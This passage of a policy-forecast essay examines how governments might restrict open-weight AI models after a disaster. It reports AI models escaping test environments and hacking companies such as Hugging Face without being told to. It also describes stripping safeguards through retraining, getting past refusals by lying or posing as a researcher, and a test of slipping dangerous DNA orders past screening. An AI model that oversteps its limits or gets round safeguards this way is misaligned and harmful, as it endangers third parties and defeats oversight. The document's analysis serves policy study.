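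This method probably works poorly for hacking because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a flaw already has most of the knowledge needed to exploit it. Biology looks more promising, since a model that wasn't trained on the specialist literature on dangerous viruses can't easily reconstruct that knowledge from the rest of its training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. When they tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text, the filtered models resisted far better than models with ordinary safeguards. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general ability. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right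 documents would get around much of the protection.

These models were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and hacking is a different subject, so the result may not carry over. Stripping a model's safeguards does not by itself restore what Moonshot left out, but anyone with enough computing power could train it further on examples of attacks. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much computing power that would take.

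Removal can also hurt defenders, because a model trained on few examples of attacks may be worse at helping a company such as Hugging Face investigate one. Still, the method lets a company keep publishing its models, which makes it attractive to a government that wants to be both open and careful. Beijing could make removal a condition of a licence.

### What Beijing might do after a disaster

If attackers used a Kimi model to shut down American hospitals, Beijing would probably first deny any connection publicly, as it did over the Korean banks. In private, officials might ask Moonshot to hold back its next model while they investigated. This would take a day or two and leave no public record, so foreigners might notice only that an expected release had not come.

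The first formal measure would probably be to suspend automatic licences for models above the limits, or to require a safety test before granting them. The ministries can revise the catalogue themselves, and they would know from the registration records which models were coming. Because the draft does not restrict online access, the measure would affect companies that publish weights but not those that only sell access, so it would count as mainly restricting open release.

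Chinese companies could bear a suspension of open releases for a while, since they could still sell access to their models abroad. It would hurt more over time, because they lack the chips to serve every foreign customer themselves, and developers abroad would start building on other models. So a delay of some months, or a rule that delays only the best models, seems more likely than a permanent ban.

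Pressure from Washington could make Beijing more or less likely to restrict releases. The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, with a channel for reporting incidents, so American officials could use it to ask for a restriction. Xi might agree in return for something such as fewer controls on chips. But if Washington had already put Moonshot on the Entity List and blamed China for the deaths, a restriction would look like an admission of guilt, and Beijing might let the next release go ahead partly to avoid that.

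## Would the response also bind developers of closed models?

A government could both restrict one model's weights and regulate every frontier developer after the same disaster. In the hospital case imagined earlier, the Commerce Department might act within three months to bar platforms from hosting a Kimi model, and Congress might require government tests of all powerful models a year later. By the test used here, that response would still mainly restrict open release. A single law can also do both. A law that requires every developer to get approval before releasing a model binds OpenAI and Anthropic, but it may stop more open releases than closed ones.

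After a large disaster in the United States, developers of closed models would probably face new duties, because members of Congress have already drafted them. Those duties would probably come after the first restrictions on open weights.

### How today's frontier rules treat open release

The frontier-wide rules that exist so far treat publishing weights as one way of releasing a model, and none of them bans it.

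| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of open release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Lighter paperwork, except for the most powerful models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Same duties as for closed models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Same duties as for closed models |
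| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027 | Same duties as for closed models |
| US pre-release reviews | Voluntary, with terms still unpublished | No restriction after release |

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from writing the technical documentation required of other developers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities. Developers of models with systemic risk have the same duties whether the model is open or closed. They must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model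 against theft.

Open models can reach that limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Kimi K2 took roughly 3 × 10^24 by the estimate given earlier, which is under a third of the limit. If computation per token grew in proportion to parameters, a model with three times as many parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would need about an eighth more training text than K2 to cross the limit.

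Most large developers show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code asks for safeguards that withstand attempts to trick or retrain the model, taking into account how the developer releases it. Nobody knows how to build such safeguards for weights that anyone can modify. The code's security requirements are easier on open developers, because the duty to guard a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) criticises an earlier draft of the code, partly because that draft's choice of systemic risks could hurt smaller developers.

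The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Someone who strips a model's safeguards usually takes on none of a developer's duties, because the Commission treats people who modify a model as new developers only if the change uses at least about a third of the original training computation.

The American state laws start at 10^26 operations, ten times the European limit. Under California's SB 53, developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and they normally have 15 days to tell the state about a serious safety incident. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the plan must cover the security of "unreleased model weights",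 so a company that plans to publish its weights must guard them only until release day. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies the means to check them. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and it does not let the state block a release.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have kept some open models from being published. Governor Hochul approved the act on condition that the legislature amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, and the amended act dropped that ban. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that legislators also dropped a duty to hire outside auditors, after months of negotiation in which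 industry had a lot of influence. Illinois did adopt yearly audits, though its law otherwise closely tracks the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three state laws might not cover the model that caused the disaster, since even a model as large as Kimi K2 was far below their threshold. If legislators discovered afterward that their law had not covered it, they would want to lower the threshold or replace it with a test of what models can do. Either change would bring more developers who publish weights under the law.

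The federal arrangement is formally voluntary. President Trump's June 2026 order sought access to the best models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Democrats at a House hearing on June 4 called this dangerously insufficient, according to Legis1. Pressure on companies has since grown. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and describes the administration's current approach as in effect a licensing system.

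### Why SB 1047 worried open-source developers

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Taken literally, this requirement would have made open release impossible, so state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, limited it to models and copies that the developer controlled.

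By that August, the exception had largely addressed the concern that the kill switch would hurt open-source developers, but some critics were not reassured. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that month that the kill switch would devastate these developers, who would fear losing programs they had built on.

They had better reason to worry about another part of the bill. It required developers to take reasonable care that neither a model nor modified versions of it created an unreasonable risk of mass deaths, or of at least $500 million in damage from, say, a cyberattack on infrastructure. The original developer stayed responsible for a modified version unless somebody had spent more than $10 million changing it, and stripping a model's safeguards costs a tiny fraction of that. If a gang had stripped a model and used it against hospitals, California's attorney general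 could have sued the company that published it and argued that publishing the weights was itself careless.

Supporters could answer that a careful company would test the weights with the safeguards removed and publish them if it found nothing dangerous. That was a good answer in 2024, when open models could do little harm by themselves. It would be less convincing now that the best open models can complete attacks on simulated company networks.

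Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it overreached and applied strict standards to basic AI functions, according to United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Its successor, SB 53, has no shutdown duty. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists that duty among the vetoed bill's most controversial provisions, because critics thought it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Wiener calls the vetoed bill a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law. After a disaster, legislators who wanted more than transparency could return to the vetoed bill's text.

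### The same rule can cost open developers more

Requirements to test a model before release or report an incident burden open and closed developers about equally. But once people have their own copies of a model's weights, its developer cannot carry out duties that continue after release, such as monitoring users, recalling the model or keeping its safeguards working.

Several American bills contain duties of this kind. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Violations could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). If a law applied the maximum fine for every day that a recalled model stayed in use, the total would reach $7.3 billion in a year, and the developer of an open-weight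 model would have no way to stop that use. A carefully written bill would include an exception like Wiener's, but Congress might omit it when drafting a bill in the weeks after a disaster.

An older Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025), would control release directly, and it expressly counts open-source release as deployment. Developers could not deploy an advanced model without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Open and closed developers would face the same requirement, but an open developer whose model did badly in testing could not rely on filters and might have to retrain it or keep the weights private.

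The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill of July 2026, is gentler. It treats publishing the weights of an existing model as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that had first sold access to a model would have to assess the risks again if it released the weights. For the very largest developers, outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Open developers could count the benefits of openness in their favour, which a flat duty to recall models would not allow.

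The same text also includes a position on the disputed question of marginal risk. It disregards the risk from information only if people can already find that information in a similar form somewhere other than an AI model. A developer would therefore struggle to defend a release by pointing out that last year's open model gives the same answers.

### The case that everyone would be bound

Legislators who want to act quickly after a disaster use the bills they already have. OpenAI admitted on July 21, 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act both appeared two days later. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who led the FRONTIER Act, had published a broader draft in early June. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her to support it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In August another member,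 Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to respond to the hack by adding rules to the FRONTIER Act on containing models during tests, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

Congress now has stronger draft bills. Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have separately drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care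 and let the government block unsafe models.

Congress will be friendlier to these bills in January 2027, when Democrats take control. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) contrasts their plans with the approach of the Republican-led Congress, which mostly promoted AI development. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, but members can reintroduce the same text on the first day of the new Congress.

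Closed models are also usually more capable. Officials who had just seen what a downloaded model could do to hospitals would ask what the stronger ones could do. Open models tend to match closed ones within months, so testing closed models would also give defenders some warning. If investigators concluded that a Chinese developer had copied an American model through distillation to make the one the attackers used, Congress might require American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to check their customers more carefully.

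The attackers might also have used both open and closed models, as the intruder in South Korea did. It would then be hard to explain to the public why only one of the two companies involved should have new duties.

Finally, few companies would fight a mild rule that applied to all developers. Nvidia's alliance accepts testing, and Dario Amodei wants to make it mandatory. OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the foundation for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Companies that publish weights would much rather accept a testing rule that also covered OpenAI than face a ban that applied only to them.

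This support may not extend to stricter rules. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. If even the company best known for asking for regulation prefers light regulation, other companies would probably resist licensing.

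### The case that only open models would be restricted

Developers of closed models could argue that their safeguards would have blocked the attackers' requests and that, if the safeguards had failed, they could have closed the account and given its records to the police. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 would support this defence, but the case of the hacker in Addis Ababa, who got past two closed models by lying, would weaken it. The defence would only have to sound plausible in the first weeks, because nobody could settle by then whether it was true.

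A foreign model is also easier to restrict. Officials can bar a Chinese model from federal agencies, and perhaps from American platforms, under powers they already have. Lasting duties on American developers would require Congress to pass a law and President Trump to sign it, or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

Even if a frontier-wide law passed quickly, it would not take full effect for some time. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, and after a disaster such an order would most likely name the model that the attackers had used.

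Opponents would add that duties on American companies could not have prevented the attack. Even if OpenAI had reported every incident on time, criminals could still have downloaded Kimi. They would be right, but Congress may impose the duties anyway.

The more serious difficulty is that Congress wrote its newest bills for a different problem, models that act without being told to. In most of the hacks by closed models in 2026, no human had told the model to break in. The main American hacking law requires intent, so it is unclear whether prosecutors could charge anyone. The SAFE AI Act would fill part of that gap by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Attackers who shut down hospitals would have acted intentionally, which is already a crime. Their attack would show a need to control misuse, which some of the new provisions were not written to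 do.

### What officials did in 2026

Incidents in 2026 mostly led to proposals about the kind of model involved. The table gives the main examples.

| Event | Models involved | Proposals that followed | First binding measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models show strong hacking ability, April–June | Closed | Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, voluntary reviews | Order to Anthropic, lifted within three weeks |
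| OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face, July | Closed | Kill switch bill, FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act | None |
| Moonshot launches Kimi K3, July | Open, Chinese | Sanctions over distillation | None |
| South Korean bank attacks become public, September–October | Mostly open, Chinese | US House report on Chinese models | Korean security checks for financial firms |

Members of Congress were already preparing both responses and using different incidents to justify them. On November 19, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their outline. Rep. Sara Jacobs justified it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) by saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". On November 20, the two House committees published their report on Chinese models, which cited the Korean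 attacks as a warning.

The December 2 hearing fits this pattern too. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats promised investigations and new rules after six months of hacks by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, argued that companies building models capable of such breaches must also secure the systems those models run on. Morgan Plummer of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for mandatory pre-release tests for dangerous hacking ability, incident reports and access for independent evaluators.

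Those proposals would also apply to frontier developers that publish weights, so Democrats would not need a separate bill after an open-model disaster. However, the hearing was about accidents at companies that control their models, so it is weaker evidence of what the same members would do if the company were in Beijing. They might support a ban on the Chinese model and then use the public's anger to pass their frontier bill. The two parties would agree more easily on the ban.

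Republicans at the hearing were less enthusiastic about new rules. Eric Burlison first wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate, and he doubted that a regulation that took two or three years to develop would still fit the technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, blamed the hacks on decisions by the people who ran the tests and thought the law could hold them responsible. But Republicans are divided. Celeste Maloy of Utah co-sponsors the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Josh Hawley has suggested making developers criminally liable for hacks by their AI agents.

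Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, more than four months after OpenAI's admission. The Commerce Department's June order shows that the executive branch can act against a closed developer much faster. But the department was worried about that developer's own models. If it used the same power after an attack that used Kimi, it would need a separate reason to send the order to OpenAI.

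Britain's plans point more clearly to rules for developers of both open and closed models. On November 30, 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will seek agreement on it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. None of the leading open-weight developers is British, so Britain has little direct control over releases and a strong interest in rules that other governments also enforce.

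The compact is only a proposal, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. After an attack on British hospitals, ministers might introduce the bill sooner, but the health service could stop using the model within days. A disaster could also make the compact both more urgent and harder to agree on. The United States and China, both G20 members, would be unlikely to sign together if Washington had just blamed Beijing for the deaths.

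## What if the model were American, or the attack far deadlier?

If attackers used an American open-weight model, the federal government would have fewer existing restrictions it could apply, and courts and state officials would matter more. A much deadlier attack would make binding rules for AI more likely wherever the model came from. After a biological attack, however, the first new rules might apply to companies that make DNA.

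### An American model

This case mattered less while American open models were weak. On October 17, 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two new American models, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection AI's first model, Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have beaten the best Western one. Amazon's Ergo came out in December. Nvidia, OpenAI and Thinking Machines have also published weights. Thinking Machines built its Inkling model for other firms to adapt and admits that it is not the best available, according to Constantin (2026) in *Thinking Machines Inkling*.

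Federal policy favours these companies. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised a supportive environment for open models and left the decision to publish with the developer. In August 2026 the White House exempted open models from its voluntary reviews (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026)). Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the exemption as covering American open-weight models and added that officials might review one later if its abilities jumped (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026)). But federal support has limits, as open-weight AI is not on the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026)).

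The government is also a customer of Reflection, which already had deals with several federal agencies when it announced Beam (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Officials could respond to an attack with Kimi by extending restrictions they already apply to Chinese models, but to restrict Beam after an attack, they would have to reverse a policy they had promoted and perhaps cancel their own contracts.

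A government that favors open models might still restrict them after an attack. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 people using rifles with bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The first Trump administration was friendly to gun owners, but it reinterpreted an old law on machine guns to cover bump stocks, while leaving the rifles themselves alone. Owners had to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in by March 2019. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover them. A similar rule for AI might ban versions of a model without safeguards but leave the original available.

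An American developer would probably take its weights down within hours and postpone its next version, because its executives are subject to American law and officials can phone them directly. The Commerce Department could still send the kind of letter described earlier, requiring a licence before the company published a successor, but officials might not send it if the company had already postponed the release. The first binding rule for AI could then be a law covering all frontier developers, since the bills Congress has ready would bind closed developers too and none singles out American open models.

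Some companies could give up open release more easily than others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder model closed. Amazon makes its money from other businesses. Reflection describes making AI open as its mission, so it would have more reason to fight restrictions.

### Lawsuits and state investigations

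Victims' families and hospitals could sue either an American developer or Moonshot, but they would struggle to get documents or money from a company in Beijing. Courts can make an American company hand over its internal messages, and Congress and state attorneys general can issue subpoenas. An American developer could therefore be blamed in more detail, though it would be harder to ban than a Chinese one.

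Lawyers suing over an attack that used Beam would start with Reflection's own *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company rated the model's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risks as "Limited", which it defines partly by comparison with similar open-weight models. This applies the marginal-risk argument to each release separately. It's a reasonable way to decide whether one more model changes the danger, but a jury might not be persuaded by the defense that Kimi K3 was already available.

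The victims would face two legal obstacles. The first is that criminals carried out the attack. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack in Istanbul, because the companies had given the attackers only the services they offered everyone. A company that publishes weights for everyone would make the same argument. The second obstacle is that weights may not count as a product, and the strictest liability rules apply to defective products. In May 2025, in a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot app could count as a product. But that app was a finished consumer service, unlike a file of weights, and the companies later settled.

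State attorneys general could use consumer-protection law if the developer had exaggerated its model's safety. Their states' new frontier laws might not help, because they apply only above a threshold of training computation. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so by the estimate used earlier for Kimi K2, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of that threshold. Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, using about 10,500 Nvidia chips. This could push the total past the European threshold of 10^25, but probably not past the one in the state laws.

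Lawsuits would take years, so they would rarely produce the first binding measure. They could still reduce open release, because if an insurer refused to cover the release of a developer's next model weights, the developer might keep them private even without a government order.

### European and mixed models

The main European developer is Mistral, in Paris. Lambert noted that it announced Mistral Large 4 in October but had not yet released the weights. If investigators traced an attack to a Mistral model, the European Commission would take the lead. It could demand documents, test the model itself, and order Mistral to withdraw it.

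The process would start quickly if the model were powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if somebody died. An order to withdraw the model could take much longer. France has protected Mistral before, and in 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict rules for general-purpose models. The Commission would also have to explain what a withdrawal would achieve if people already had copies.

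European victims may find it easier to sue. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to apply a new directive that treats software as a product, so people can claim for deaths and injuries without proving carelessness. The directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity. Judges would have to decide whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights partly to attract paying customers.

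The US government would have less power over Mistral than over Moonshot. The supply-chain order it could use against a Chinese model applies only to countries it considers adversaries, and France is not one. Federal agencies could stop using a Mistral model, and American platforms would probably remove it if officials asked. Beyond that, the US would mostly have to rely on the French government and the EU.

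Many models are the work of developers in more than one country. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. If attackers used a model like that, American politicians could correctly call it Chinese, and Chinese officials could just as correctly say that an American company had changed and published it. The order removing DeepSeek from federal agencies also covers products built on its models, which suggests that American officials would look at the base model. Victims' lawyers would sue the American company, because it has assets they could collect.

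The first measure would therefore probably be the same as for a fully Chinese model. The cases would differ later, when American companies that adapt Chinese models had to prove they had tested their versions. A developer that had only improved a model's French would resent being held to the same rule as someone who had removed its safeguards.

### A biological attack

Reflection's report contains some of the latest public evidence on open models and biology. The company ran 13 open models through tests written by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. One test has 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, with Beam scoring highest. A score of 31% beats the median expert, even when experts answer only questions in their own fields.

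A test made up of questions cannot show whether a model's answers would make anyone better at laboratory work. Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. It also had no group working without an AI model, so it could not show how much either model helped compared with an ordinary internet search.

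The models differed much more in what they refused. Reflection gave them 398 requests that SecureBio thinks a model should turn down. The highest refusal rate was 77.1%. Beam refused 64.6%, and ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or less. Those ten included the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and the American models Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, so a ban on Chinese models would leave some models with low refusal rates available. Refusals also matter less for open models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers have already used further training to strip safeguards from an open-weight model and recover hazardous information about pandemic germs. An open model's knowledge is therefore a better guide to its danger than its refusal rate.

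Investigators would probably need longer to connect a biological attack to a model than to connect a hack to one. An outbreak can look natural at first, and the attacker may leave no digital trace at the scene. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI took until 2008 to name its suspect. But in May 2002, while the sender was still unidentified, Congress passed a law requiring laboratories that held dangerous germs to register with the government.

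The obvious target for new rules today would be the companies that make DNA to order. A customer sends them a genetic sequence and receives the physical DNA, which a laboratory can use for research or, in the worst case, to build a virus. Many check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and verify their customers' identities. American policy has relied mainly on voluntary screening and conditions on federal research money. The 2025 Action Plan called for every institution with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen. The European Commission proposed binding rules for the industry in December 2025.

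Screening has a political advantage over restricting weights because it works whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or none. It would also affect a fairly small industry with little public following. However, an attacker might avoid screening by using a germ from nature or buying from a supplier that does not screen.

AI could also weaken the screening. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model can get orders for dangerous DNA past screening software. Kimi K3 had the highest average score in Reflection's comparison, at 46.2%. The test has only ten tasks, other AI models graded the answers, and nobody ordered any DNA. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduced the test, recommends limiting this ability in all models and strengthening the screening. It calls for particular care with open weights and suggests that some less dangerous abilities could be available to people who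 prove who they are.

A biological attack would change the order in which measures were adopted more than the final result. DNA suppliers would probably face binding rules first. If investigators later found an open model on the attacker's computer, Congress might require developers to remove dangerous biology from training data or to prove that their models lack it. That rule would probably cover closed models too, though it would be hardest on companies that publish weights.

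### A terrorist attack

Terrorists who use guns or explosives need less expertise than people who build biological weapons, so an AI model could help them in more ordinary ways, such as planning. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tries to stop terrorists exploiting the internet, reported a pilot test of 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. Two of the open-weight models were versions with their safeguards deliberately removed.

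The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers to harmful requests. They wrote each request three ways: with an openly violent purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher's question. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they gave a warning and then helped. Claiming to be a researcher raised the rate of help from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same.

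Closed models were not consistently safer than open ones. Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. By contrast, one of the two modified models helped with 89% of requests and the other with all of them.

The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and four closed models are too few to represent the industry. Each request was a single message, so the test did not measure what a persistent user could get by arguing. It also measured what the models wrote, not whether anybody could use it to carry out an attack.

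Even so, the results make a blanket restriction on open release harder to defend than one aimed at modified versions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that further training can strip the safeguards from closed models too, if developers offer it to customers, as researchers showed with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Closed developers can at least stop offering it. The risks from open and closed models also overlap, because attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

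Governments already have some law to build on. Since 1999, US federal law has banned distributing instructions for making explosives when the distributor intends them to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans to use them for one. Congress took more than four years after the Oklahoma City bombing to pass that law. It would cover somebody who gave a modified model to a terrorist, but not a company that released weights publicly. In February 2025, Britain announced plans to criminalise possessing AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. Ministers could propose a similar offence for models adapted for terrorism.

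Deaths alone might not be enough to produce such a law. Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which somebody used AI for practical help, and links them to more than 70 deaths, though the count doesn't show that the attacks would have failed without AI. No government has responded by banning open release. The cases are scattered and involve at least 11 different tools, so politicians have no single model to blame.

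### Deaths, repeated attacks and ready-made rules

A single attack that kills many people puts much more pressure on a government than the same number of deaths spread over years. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons within a month of the 2019 Christchurch shootings, which killed 51 people. In the United States, a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, and a bill for wider background checks failed in the Senate four months later. People in both countries wanted action, but New Zealand's single-chamber parliament passed the ban almost unanimously, while American gun owners had enough allies in the Senate to block the bill.

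American open-weight developers also have allies, as the industry letter of July 2026 showed, but far fewer committed voters support them than support gun owners. Even fewer support Chinese developers. A death toll in the hundreds would therefore probably overcome opposition to a ban on one Chinese model. It is less clear that it would overcome opposition to a general ban on publishing weights, because American companies would fight such a ban much harder.

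For stolen data, the Korean case remains the best guide. Regulators can order the victims to improve their security, and few people will demand more. The harder cases fall between data theft and a far deadlier attack, such as one that closes hospitals for a week but causes no death that doctors can clearly attribute to it. Officials might wait to see whether it happened again.

A second attack would matter most if it used a different model. After one attack, officials can blame a careless developer, and banning that developer's model looks like a solution. If attackers switched to another company's weights a month later, the ban would look pointless, and the debate would shift to open release as a whole. Governments could also leave models alone and impose security duties, like those Britain introduced after WannaCry and NotPetya.

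How quickly officials acted would also depend on what measures they had ready. If an attack using a Chinese model had come the day after the House committees published their report on Chinese models, officials would already have had a list of recommended bans. For an attack using an American model, they would have had only bills covering the whole frontier, and the administration still preferred cooperation. In September 2026 the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. A disaster could change that preference, but it would not by itself produce a finished bill on American weights.

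### What the public thinks

Polls show strong support for regulating AI, but they provide little evidence of attitudes to open release. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), 65% preferred a system in which companies "would be required to submit" their most advanced models for government review before release, and 22% preferred voluntary review. The answers hardly differed by party, and the margin of error was 4.2 points.

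In the same poll, 64% of respondents, including 72% of Republicans, supported "export controls and restrictions to limit the sharing of AI software and hardware" with countries such as China and Russia. That question is about keeping American technology from adversaries, so it does not show whether voters would ban a Chinese model that Americans already use. The poll also found that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". A developer cannot switch off weights that others have downloaded. Respondents were not told this, and some might change their answer if they knew that requiring an off switch could rule out open models.

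Two other surveys point the same way. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and people worried more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself becoming a threat. An attack with a downloaded model would be the kind of harm that worried them more.

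Only one of the available surveys covers restrictions on open models, and it is nearly useless for this forecast because its participants were self-selected and its questions favoured Beijing's position. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran it on its own foreign-language platforms in July 2026 and received 4,717 responses within a day. According to *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026), 82.1% of respondents agreed that limiting open models or foreign AI companies in the name of national security or intellectual property would hurt the whole AI ecosystem.

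No published survey appears to cover what governments should do after a disaster traced to an open-weight model, or whether the response should depend on the model's country of origin. Existing polls suggest that voters would accept mandatory testing for every developer, but nothing in them suggests that voters would object if a narrower ban came first.

### Four cases compared

The forecasts below assume a cyberattack with American victims and leave aside police work. The case with an American model and many deaths is the least certain, because the developer might withdraw its model before anyone ordered it to.

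| Case | Likeliest first binding measure | Would it restrict open release? | Confidence (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model, data theft | Regulators order the affected firms to fix their security | No | Medium, about 65% |
| Chinese model, mass casualties | Federal agencies must stop using the model | Yes | High, about 80% |
| American model, data theft | Regulators order the affected firms to fix their security | No | Fairly high, about 75% |
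| American model, mass casualties | The Commerce Department requires a licence before the developer publishes its next version | Yes | Low, about 45% |
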